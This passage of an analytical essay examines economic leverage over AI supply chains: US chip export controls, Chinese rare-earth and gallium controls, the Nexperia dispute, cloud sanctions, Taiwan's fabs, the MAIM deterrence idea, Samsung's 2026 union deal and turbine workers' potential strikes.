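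Model providers face the same danger from their own suppliers. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk also reserved the right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's customers would share that risk, though they have no contract with SpaceX.

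### What routers and open-weight models can replace

The best argument against worrying about any one provider is that models are unusually easy to swap. A router, which forwards requests to many models, can switch automatically when one fails. For simple tasks such as sorting emails, several models may do equally well, so a short outage or sudden cut-off need not matter much.

A router cannot guarantee that the alternatives are independent. In June 2025, a software fault at Google Cloud also disrupted Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models. According to Tauschek, this happened because Cloudflare relied on outside storage that failed in the same incident. The router is also one more component that everything passes through, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

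Open-weight models give stronger protection against withdrawal, because once an organisation has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back or quietly change them. Italian users who lost access to DeepSeek's chatbot could still run its models on their own machines or through another company. Notebookcheck recommends a local model as a fallback for individuals, although models small enough for a phone or home computer are less capable than the large cloud models.

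A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so running it requires at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for the text it is processing. An organisation that rents those accelerators still depends on a cloud provider, while one that owns them has to pay for them even when they stand idle. An organisation that starts looking for accelerators only after its provider fails may find many other customers looking too.

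## Can a state turn a chokepoint into leverage?

A government that controls a chokepoint can do damage by closing it. Winning concessions is harder, because the target may choose to accept the damage rather than meet the government's demand.

### Dependence as a source of power

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that Germany could use trade to pressure its smaller neighbours before the Second World War because they depended on that trade more than Germany did. Suppose a small country sends 60 percent of its exports to a large one, and these make up 2 percent of the large country's imports. Stopping trade would hurt both, but only the small country would face a crisis, so the large one can use the threat as leverage. Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade among many partners. The index he designed to measure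 trade concentration later became the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI).

Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at networks in which most connections pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or deny others access to it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. The United States and its European allies have done both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks.

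To use a hub as leverage, a state needs laws and agencies that can give the hub's owner orders, so having the hub on its territory isn't enough. A state's jurisdiction can also reach beyond its borders. For example, the United States restricts some chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan on the grounds that TSMC uses American tools and software.

Farrell and Newman argued against the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought that networks mostly make countries depend on each other and that one-sided dependence tends to fade. The cases below partly support both sides.

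### When a target gives in

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turn these ideas into a formal model. The target, which can be a foreign firm or a government, is free to refuse. It complies only if

value with access − cost of the demand ≥ value without access

The most a state can demand of a firm is the difference between what the firm earns with access and what it would earn without it. A firm that earns 100 with access and 40 without it will accept a demand that costs it up to 60. If a second supplier would let it earn 85 without access, it will refuse any demand that costs it more than 15.

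The same three economists show how quickly this limit falls in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). If a state controls a share ω of the foreign supply of an input and withholds it, the buyer's cost for a comparable mix of foreign supplies is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − ω))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of the input. The table assumes a σ of 2 and a firm that earns a profit of 100, spends 5 on the input and always needs the same amount.

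| Share the state controls | Cost of the input after a cut-off | Most the firm would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as high | 5 |
| 80% | 5 times | 20 |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 |
| 99% | 100 times | 100 (it would have to close) |

A demand that costs the firm 30 would succeed if the state controlled 90 percent of supply but fail at 80 percent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a tenth of the market can protect a small or medium-sized economy from much of the pressure. For manufactured goods they use a σ of 6, at which a state with 90 percent control can raise the cost by only 58 percent.

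These figures hold only when the target is small and has time to adjust. A supplier with a tenth of the market can replace the lost supply of one small country, but not of the United States and Europe at once. The model also assumes that firms can rearrange their purchases, which a car maker with two weeks' stock of magnets can't do. A threat can therefore be much stronger in its first months than the formula implies.

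States can strengthen a threat by combining it with others. A company that might do without American chips may still give in if it would also lose access to dollar payments. Targets can weaken a threat by preparing for it. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives the example of ASML's machines, which are a source of power over China only while China can't buy or build close substitutes.

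Even successful economic pressure rarely brings full compliance. For that reason, the political scientist David Baldwin held that its results should be compared with what would have happened without it, and *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) takes the same approach.

### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the fastest accelerators and the tools for making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, which make many of those tools, added their own controls in 2023. The United States wanted to deny China this technology to slow its military use of AI and its advanced chipmaking, and did not offer to lift the controls in exchange for a concession. That changed in 2025, when chips became part of wider trade negotiations.

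| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest accelerators and for chipmaking tools | Nvidia designed slower versions for China |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the slower versions | Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits |
| April 2025 | H20 exports halted | Washington reversed the decision three months later, and Beijing discouraged purchases |
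| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Beijing required its own import licences |
| November 2026 | New export rules | Nvidia announced a day later that it had stopped shipping H200s to China |

Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the United States lifted its ban on H20 sales to China. The United States also let Nvidia route H200 chips through American territory so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

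Few of the AI chips the United States has approved for China seem to have arrived. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. If all the approved chips were about as fast as an H200, they would have nearly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

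Deliveries then picked up. Nvidia sold China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed 30,000 dollars each, that is 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. The company has dropped these sales from its forecasts, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

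Beijing was one reason for the low numbers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that a government that expects pressure will defend itself this way, by subsidising the home alternative and restricting the foreign product, even though its own firms would rather buy the better chip.

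The controls have had some success in denying China computing power, because Chinese companies would almost certainly own more of the world's AI computing power without them. But those companies still released nearly half of the frontier models of 2025. The controls have achieved much less as leverage. Washington collected a tariff and may have gained some goodwill in trade talks, but Beijing has made no known political concession in return for chips.

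Using chip sales as a bargaining tool also conflicts with using export controls to deny chips, because every chip Washington sells as part of a bargain weakens the denial. Accelerators keep working for years after delivery, so Washington can later threaten to withhold only future shipments.

American companies also resisted the controls, which makes a threat to withhold chips less credible. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

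### Chinese controls on minerals

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, shortly after the Dutch government announced its controls on chipmaking tools. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. If China was trying to make Washington relax its chip controls, it failed, because Washington tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

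Prices outside China rose to several times those inside, but buyers had stocks and found indirect supply routes. In the five months after the ban, the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined, and some of it was probably Chinese.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These are metals, some of which keep the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Car makers held small stocks and could not redesign their motors in time. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. In the talks that followed, China agreed to issue licences faster, and the United States lifted new restrictions on jet engine parts and chip design software.

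In October 2025 China went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of its rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he and President Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended its new rules for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The United States cut a tariff and suspended a month-old rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company.

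China therefore won a concession on American export controls, which Washington had long described as a matter of national security and not open to bargaining. But most of what it won was the removal of measures the United States had introduced that same year. The older controls on chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force.

The contrast between gallium and magnets fits the condition under which a target yields. China dominates the supply of both, but magnet buyers faced factory closures within weeks, while gallium buyers mostly paid higher prices for a material they use in small amounts.

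### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple car chips, many of which cost only a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and took away Wingtech's control of its Nexperia shares.

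The United States had put Wingtech on its export blacklist in 2024, and the new ownership rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court papers show that American officials told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations to get the Dutch government to back down. Those operations packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. The chips are easy to make, but car makers have to spend months testing a replacement before they can use it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other companies cut working hours.

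After the truce between Trump and Xi, China began to grant exemptions, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control. Nexperia's European arm had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant, which began looking for Chinese wafers instead.

China quickly got much of what it wanted by cutting off a product that few people had considered strategic. Neither side could make finished chips without the other, as Keohane and Nye would have expected. The dispute also led both halves of the company to look for ways to operate independently, so the same threat would probably be weaker a second time.

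### What Washington can order a cloud provider to do

Cloud services, unlike chips, let a government reach data that a customer has already stored and end a service that the customer is already using.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Customers can limit what a provider can read by keeping the only encryption key. But a cloud service normally has to decrypt data before an AI model can process them, so this protects stored files better than it protects prompts.

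Washington can use sanctions law to deny access to cloud services. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency and forbid American companies to deal with listed people, organisations or whole governments. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with American sanctions, and it reversed the decision only after Washington granted a licence. Farrell and Newman were therefore too cautious about cloud services when they judged, earlier that year, that the United States could extract information from internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other states.

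The best-known case concerns Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Trump sanctioned him in February 2025 over the court's investigations of Israel and the United States. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Who decided to disconnect him is still disputed, but there would have been no reason to do so without the sanctions.

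The pressure did not get the court to withdraw its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders in 2025. That October, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

European law poses a risk too, not just American law. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

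According to a Computer Weekly analysis cited in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026), 95 percent of British public bodies paid for hyperscale cloud services in 2023/24, or 99 percent including software that runs on those clouds. Of the 17.7 billion pounds that went to large technology suppliers, 9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. The percentages show how widespread the dependence on hyperscalers is but not how serious, because a council that stores a few files in the cloud counts the same as one that runs its social services there.

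Washington is unlikely to threaten to cut off the whole British government, because the hyperscalers would lose the revenue and customers in every other country would start looking for alternatives. An order that affects one official (as in the Khan case), one agency or one set of records would harm the United States far less, so it is a more believable threat.

### Do Taiwan's fabs deter an attack?

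The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield". The argument is that China would hurt its own economy by attacking, because its factories need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States has a strong reason to defend the island, because it makes nearly all of America's AI processors.

The deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip fabs does not depend on its government carrying out a threat, because fighting would stop production anyway. An invader could not simply run the fabs, since they depend on foreign engineers, chemicals and spare parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States does.

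Only part of that loss counts as deterrence by the fabs, because China would lose trade with the United States in a war over Taiwan even if the island made no chips. To deter an invasion, the extra loss from the fabs has to outweigh what China's leaders would gain from taking Taiwan. It might not if they regard unification as a matter of national survival or of their own hold on power.

American export controls also weaken the shield. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers on American orders. China therefore has fewer of these chips to lose, while the United States depends on them as much as ever. In a long rivalry over AI, Beijing might see an advantage in a halt in production that hurt American developers more than its own. But China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, so this objection applies mainly to accelerators.

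Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan strengthen the deterrent by threatening to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. The threat would make the island less valuable to an invader, but carrying it out would destroy Taiwan's largest source of income after an attack. The threat would also add little deterrence if Liu is right that the fabs would stop anyway.

American policy weakens the other part of the argument. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the United States should make half of the chips it uses, and Taiwan's government rejected a 50-50 split. New fabs in Arizona protect American buyers from an earthquake or a blockade, but they also reduce the American interest in defending Taiwan. This effect will be small for some years, because TSMC introduces each new manufacturing process in Taiwan first.

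China has not attacked Taiwan, but that is weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry protects it. American forces, Taiwan's own defences and the difficulty of an invasion by sea could each explain why China has not attacked.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

A state could also threaten to destroy a rival's computing power instead of withholding supplies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this possibility will restrain the race to build AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. If one state came close, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore have reason to sabotage the project by corrupting its training runs, attacking its computers or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. Because every leading state knows this, the paper argues, none would dare to bid openly for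 dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the AI powers' position. To keep MAIM stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

The concentration of computing makes the threat possible. A leading training run needs a very large number of accelerators with fast links between them, housed in buildings large enough to be seen by satellite. The drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that such buildings are easy to damage. But those attacks came during a war, so they do not show that a threat would have stopped anyone from building data centres.

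MAIM has to meet the same kind of condition as an embargo. Suppose finishing the project is worth G to a state, a successful attack would cost it D, and an attack would succeed with probability p. The state gives up only if

p > G ÷ (G + D)

If the project is worth ten times the loss an attack would inflict (D), the attack needs more than a 91 percent chance of success to deter the project. The required chance rises with the project's value, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to be enormous. They could answer that D includes the risk of war between nuclear powers. That risk makes the threat more frightening but less credible, because the attacker would face the same war.

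Spreading computing power across many sites lowers p. The average large data centre that Epoch AI tracks holds less than half a percent of the world's AI computing power. An attack on the right one could still ruin a training run, but developers can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere and resume on other machines. An attacker might have to hit many sites repeatedly to end a project for good.

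Another problem, raised by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, is that rivals may not be able to tell when a project has become dangerous. Nuclear deterrence responds to something visible, such as a missile launch. An improvement in software may leave no trace that outsiders can see, and the same machines serve chatbots and train new models. A state could therefore act too late to deter the project, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary product. More openness about data centres would help, but it would also show attackers where to strike.

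MAIM therefore plausibly describes what a frightened government might do, but it is much less convincing as a stable system because it depends on rivals agreeing about where the danger begins.

### When leverage lasts

Leverage lasts longest when the target needs many years to develop a substitute, and China's progress in chipmaking has been very uneven. In 2023 the Chinese foundry SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone without EUV machines. It printed the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. By late 2025, according to press reports, Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government was targeting for 2028. China has hired former ASML engineers, so it could reach volume production in less than the roughly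 13 years ASML took, but the Dutch and American hold over lithography will probably last several more years.

American leverage over finished accelerators is already weaker, because China makes its own, though they are not yet as good or as plentiful as American ones. James describes Chinese chips as dominating their home market. That partly reflects the absence of competition. Chinese companies sought permission to buy 3.4 million American chips, which suggests that their own suppliers could not meet demand. Some of Huawei's early success also depended on Taiwan. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese customer after investigators found a TSMC-made processor in a Huawei accelerator.

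US export controls helped to create a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips by giving Chinese designers customers who could not buy from Nvidia. That alone doesn't mean the United States should have sold freely, because China had planned to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and unrestricted sales would have given its developers much more computing power in the meantime. The frequent policy reversals since 2025 are harder to defend than the controls themselves. A Chinese company that can buy American chips in one quarter but not the next has a strong reason to invest in alternatives, so the United States neither reliably denies China the chips nor keeps it dependent on them.

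Mineral buyers have also started to look for other suppliers. Akimitsu argues that they can succeed, because governments can build refineries even though they can't move deposits. In 2025 the Australian company Lynas produced separated dysprosium, one of the seven restricted rare earths, in Malaysia. The Pentagon bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. In October 2025 the American and Australian governments backed a plant in Western Australia to recover about 100 tonnes of gallium a year, roughly a tenth of world supply. If the plant works, China's share of gallium supply would fall from 99 to about 90 percent. In the example above, that would cut what a small buyer would concede from 100 to 45.

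Japan's experience suggests that efforts to reduce dependence on a dominant supplier help but take a long time. China held back rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when it supplied about 90 percent of Japan's rare earth imports. Japan invested in the mining company Lynas, built stockpiles and used less, and a decade later China's share had fallen to about 60 percent. Most other countries did little, because Chinese exports soon resumed and prices collapsed.

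A supplier can also regain leverage by lowering its prices. Clayton and colleagues point out that a state seeking power may want to sell cheaply, because low prices discourage others from building alternatives. If China relaxed its controls and flooded the market, the new gallium and magnet plants would survive only as long as governments or customers were willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

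## Does dependence on skilled workers give leverage to labour or to states?

Chip plants, turbine factories and AI developers all depend on skilled workers they could not quickly replace. These workers can threaten to withhold their labour. Governments can also withhold it, by forbidding engineers to work for a rival country, and can stop workers from striking at home.

### Where workers' power comes from

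In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguishes two kinds of worker power. *Associational power* comes from organisations such as unions and parties, while *structural power* comes from workers' position in the economy, whether or not they have organised.

Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003), as described in Selwyn's *Workers' power under global capitalism* (2007), divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have *marketplace bargaining power* when their skills are scarce, and *workplace bargaining power* when a stoppage in one place halts work elsewhere. In a car factory that assembles parts as soon as they are made, a stoppage in one small workshop can halt the whole plant. An engineer with an offer from a rival company can use marketplace power individually, but workplace power usually requires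 workers to organise, because one absent worker rarely stops a plant.

An employer, like a state facing an embargo, gives in if refusing would cost more than the demand. Leaving aside lasting damage, the most that a strike threat can win is roughly

V × s × d

where V is the employer's daily profit, s is the share of it that the strike would wipe out, and d is the number of days the employer expects the strike to last. If a company earns 10 million dollars a day and a strike would stop half of its output for 20 days, it should concede up to 100 million.

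So a strike has to stop output and keep it stopped. It will be short if the employer can find replacements, the strikers drift back to work or the government orders them back. In the example, if a court ordered the strikers back after five days, the most the company should concede would fall to 25 million.

### Samsung's workers organise

In September 2025 the memory maker SK Hynix agreed to share 10 percent of its annual operating profit with its staff for ten years, with no cap on bonuses. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) puts that share at no less than $460,000 per employee, based on profit forecasts for 2026. Samsung, its main rival, paid no performance bonuses in 2024 because its chip business had been losing money.

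JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports that Samsung's largest union then grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026. SK Hynix had given Samsung's workers a reason to organise, and the union's chairman, Choi Seung-ho, said about 200 of them had moved there in four months.

The union demanded that Samsung put 15 percent of the chip division's operating profit into bonuses every year and remove a cap on bonuses of 50 percent of salary. Samsung objected that chip profits rise and fall sharply and that the union wanted too much for workers in loss-making units, according to Newsday (2026). The union announced an 18-day strike from 21 May, and about 48,000 members planned to take part.

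Two earlier stoppages gave some idea of what such a strike could do:

| | July 2024 | 23–24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5,000–6,500 | about 40,000 at a rally |
| Length | three days, then open-ended | one night shift |
| Effect on output | none, according to Samsung | memory down 18%, contract chipmaking down 58%, according to the union |

Samsung said the 2024 strike did not disrupt production (AFP, *Samsung says 'no disruption' to production despite strike*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) attributed the strike's small effect to low turnout and automated production lines. The strikers went back to work without winning any concessions (Strata-gee, *Samsung employees return to work as union ends strike with no concessions*).

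The 2026 figures appear in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026). Samsung declined to comment on them, and the union had an interest in reporting large figures. The difference from 2024 is still plausible, because at least six times as many people took part. But output of memory chips, which earned the division's profits, fell much less than output from contract chipmaking, which was losing money.

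### What the strike might have cost

Estimates of the potential loss ranged from about 4 trillion won (2.7 billion dollars) to 100 trillion. The lowest comes from JPMorgan, which expected 18 days of reduced production to cost Samsung a little over 4 trillion won in revenue. The effect of the April stoppage suggests a similar loss. If memory output fell by 18 percent for 18 days, Samsung would lose the equivalent of 3.2 days of production. Reports at the time assumed that the chip division would make a profit of 300 trillion won in 2026, or 0.82 trillion a day, so the lost profit would be about 2.7 trillion.

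The highest estimate, 100 trillion won, equals four months of the division's expected profit. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok used this figure for damage to the whole economy, including exports, financial markets and Samsung's partner companies (The Korea Times, *PM welcomes Samsung Electronics pay talks, warns of possible emergency arbitration*, 2026), but some newspapers presented it as Samsung's own loss. Samsung would probably have lost that much only if the strike had stopped the plants completely, ruined the wafers inside them and kept production down for months.

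Losing customers could also have raised the cost to Samsung. *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* quotes an economist named Song, who feared that large technology companies would switch to suppliers such as TSMC and be hard to win back. That risk was greater in contract chipmaking than in memory, because memory was scarce in 2026 and only three companies made HBM, so buyers had almost no alternatives.

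### The court and the government step in

On 18 May a court in Suwon ordered the unions to keep safety systems running and protect wafers from damage, with normal staffing for both. Each union would have to pay 100 million won (about 66,000 dollars) for every day it disobeyed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*. The court also barred strikers from occupying key facilities but refused to stop the union from urging members to join the strike.

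Both sides claimed that the ruling supported them. Samsung wanted about 7,000 people, 9 percent of the chip division, to keep working. The union replied that the court had accepted weekend staffing as normal, so fewer workers were needed (Kim Nam-Hee, 2026, *'Maintain normal levels' in court ruling*). Under either interpretation, the strike could still have cut production but was less likely to damage equipment or spoil wafers, which made the largest loss estimates less plausible.

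The government had a stronger power, emergency mediation. Korea's labour minister can suspend a strike for 30 days if it threatens serious harm to the economy. If mediation then fails, a state commission can impose terms that both sides must accept. Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority* counts only four uses since 1963, the last two against airline pilots in 2005. The prime minister threatened on 17 May to use the power again. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions objected that if economic importance was enough, workers at any major company could lose the right to strike.

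Samsung's workers were powerful because of their position in the economy, which also gave the government a reason to stop them from striking. But using its power to do so would have meant a fight with the entire union movement. Instead, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, joined the talks on the afternoon of 20 May, and the two sides announced a deal about 90 minutes before the strike was due to start.

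### What the workers won

Samsung agreed to put 10.5 percent of its chip division's operating profit into a new, uncapped bonus for ten years. It will pay the bonus in shares, and only if the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035 (Shim and Yang, 2026, *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern*). Nearly 74 percent of the union members who voted approved the deal on 27 May.

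News reports gave very different figures for the bonuses, but most are consistent once the bonus pool is divided. If the division earns 300 trillion won, the pool is 31.5 trillion. Kim Hyun-il (2026) explains in *Samsung Electronics' largest union loses majority status as 18,000 members quit* that everyone in the division shares 40 percent of the pool equally, and the rest goes to units according to their earnings. With about 78,000 people in the division, the equal share is 161.5 million won each.

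| Employees | Expected bonus for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory | 567–590 million won (about $370,000–390,000) |
| Contract chipmaking and chip design | about 162 million won (about $105,000) |
| Phones, televisions and appliances | about 6 million won in shares (about $4,000) |

The $416,000 in some headlines was for a memory worker with a salary of 80 million won. It probably includes the ordinary bonus, which would be 40 million won at the old cap. Without that bonus, the figure is 586 million won, which is within the range in the table.

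Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, reports a bonus of about $370,000 for each of the 78,000 employees the deal covers. That figure can only be right for memory workers, since the division's average would be about 404 million won, or $270,000. JURIST puts the pool at 11.5 to 12 percent of profit, perhaps because it also counts the ordinary bonus. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* (2026), the 40–60 split starts in 2027, so the 2026 payments could still differ from these forecasts.

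Samsung will pay far more each year than an 18-day strike would have cost on JPMorgan's estimate, so fear of losing production can't fully explain the deal. Samsung also had to stop its engineers from leaving for SK Hynix, and it may have been willing to pay much of the money without the threat of a strike. Gioino reports that management had offered about 13 percent of operating profit, but for 2026 only. If so, the union's main gain was the ten-year commitment. Korea JoongAng Daily describes an offer of 10 percent under the existing cap, in which case the workers won much more.

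Samsung's shareholders also seemed relieved. Its shares rose nearly 8 percent the morning after the deal.

### The union loses its majority

Workers outside the memory business began to leave the union within days. By 4 June it had 58,270 members, 6,170 short of a majority of Samsung's 128,881 employees, and two rival unions had grown to about 21,000 each. The Investor (2026) reports complaints that the union "only takes care of memory workers". While it had a majority, it could appoint workers' representatives directly and chair the council where staff and management meet. It now has to coordinate with its rivals in the next pay talks.

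The divisions at Samsung have continued. In November somebody applied to set up a sixth union, which is likely to recruit in the phone and appliance business, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

Memory workers could probably still threaten production on their own. But the union needed members from across the company to become the majority union, then negotiated a deal that gave many of them very little. Some departments have more structural power than others, so a union that uses that power fully can split its own membership.

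Unions at other Korean companies soon made similar demands. Hyundai's car workers held partial strikes to demand up to 30 percent of profit, and staff at the messaging company Kakao walked out for the first time, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung's US$400,000 bonus* (2026).

In September the government made such demands harder to pursue by issuing guidelines that let employers refuse to bargain over bonuses fixed as a share of profit, according to The Korea Times (2026). Samsung can also refuse to bargain over its planned plants in the country's south-west, unless it restructures its workforce to move there. Silver found that car makers often responded to strong unions by building factories elsewhere, but that labour conflict eventually arose there too. A new fab takes years to build, so Samsung could not have avoided the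 2026 strike by building elsewhere, but new plants could weaken a future strike.

### Could turbine workers hold up data centres?

In the United States, Ben Carroll, an organiser with the Southern Workers Assembly, argues that workers could slow the AI build-out by organising the factories that supply its power equipment. His article for Jacobin (2026) starts from the concentration of the turbine industry. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make more than 75 percent of the world's gas turbines, and GE Vernova's order book is full into 2030. Their main American plants are all in the South:

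| Company | Plant | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Greenville, South Carolina | over 2,500 |
| Siemens Energy | Charlotte, North Carolina | about 1,500 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Savannah, Georgia | over 500 |

Several plants that make large power transformers, which are also scarce, are in the same region. Data centres need this equipment, customers wait more than a year for it, and companies are unlikely to abandon factories they have just spent heavily on. Carroll concludes that a few thousand workers could have great influence over AI and wants them to be ready for a general strike planned for May 2028.

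His case for workplace bargaining power is sound, but it applies more to the turbines' buyers than to their makers. If a strike stops a plant with orders until 2030 for four weeks, every later delivery slips by about four weeks, which could be expensive for a developer with an otherwise finished data centre. The manufacturer keeps most of its orders, because customers who left would have to join the back of another queue. It makes up the lost sales at the end of the backlog, so it has less reason to give in than a company whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

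Buyers also have some alternatives. Carroll himself mentions batteries and smaller turbines based on jet engines. All three companies also have factories abroad, and existing data centres would not lose power if new turbines arrived late.

The bigger obstacle is weak organisation. Fewer than 3 percent of workers in North and South Carolina belonged to a union in 2024, compared with about 10 percent nationally. Carroll describes a network that is only beginning to form, partly by encouraging activists to take jobs in the plants, and does not claim that the turbine workers are ready to strike. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the president could also ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangered national health or safety.

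Strikers at GE Vernova would also struggle to win Carroll's demands, because the company could raise wages but has no say in how Amazon uses AI or how the government taxes AI profits. To change either, they would have to hurt GE Vernova's customers or the wider economy enough to make politicians act, and that harm would also give politicians a reason to end the strike.

### Why construction unions side with technology companies

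Some of the electricians and pipefitters who build data centres already have strong unions, and they have mostly used their position to support construction. Levy (2026) reports in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that unions opposed a proposed moratorium in Maine and stricter rules in Illinois, and that their members speak in favour of new projects at local meetings.

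Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, argued that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". His union has people on more than 90 percent of American data-centre projects, by its own count. But a site with some union members may still be able to replace them, and a builders' association estimates that only about a third of data-centre construction labour belongs to a union. McManus does, however, have a reason to understate his union's power, because he has chosen not to use it.

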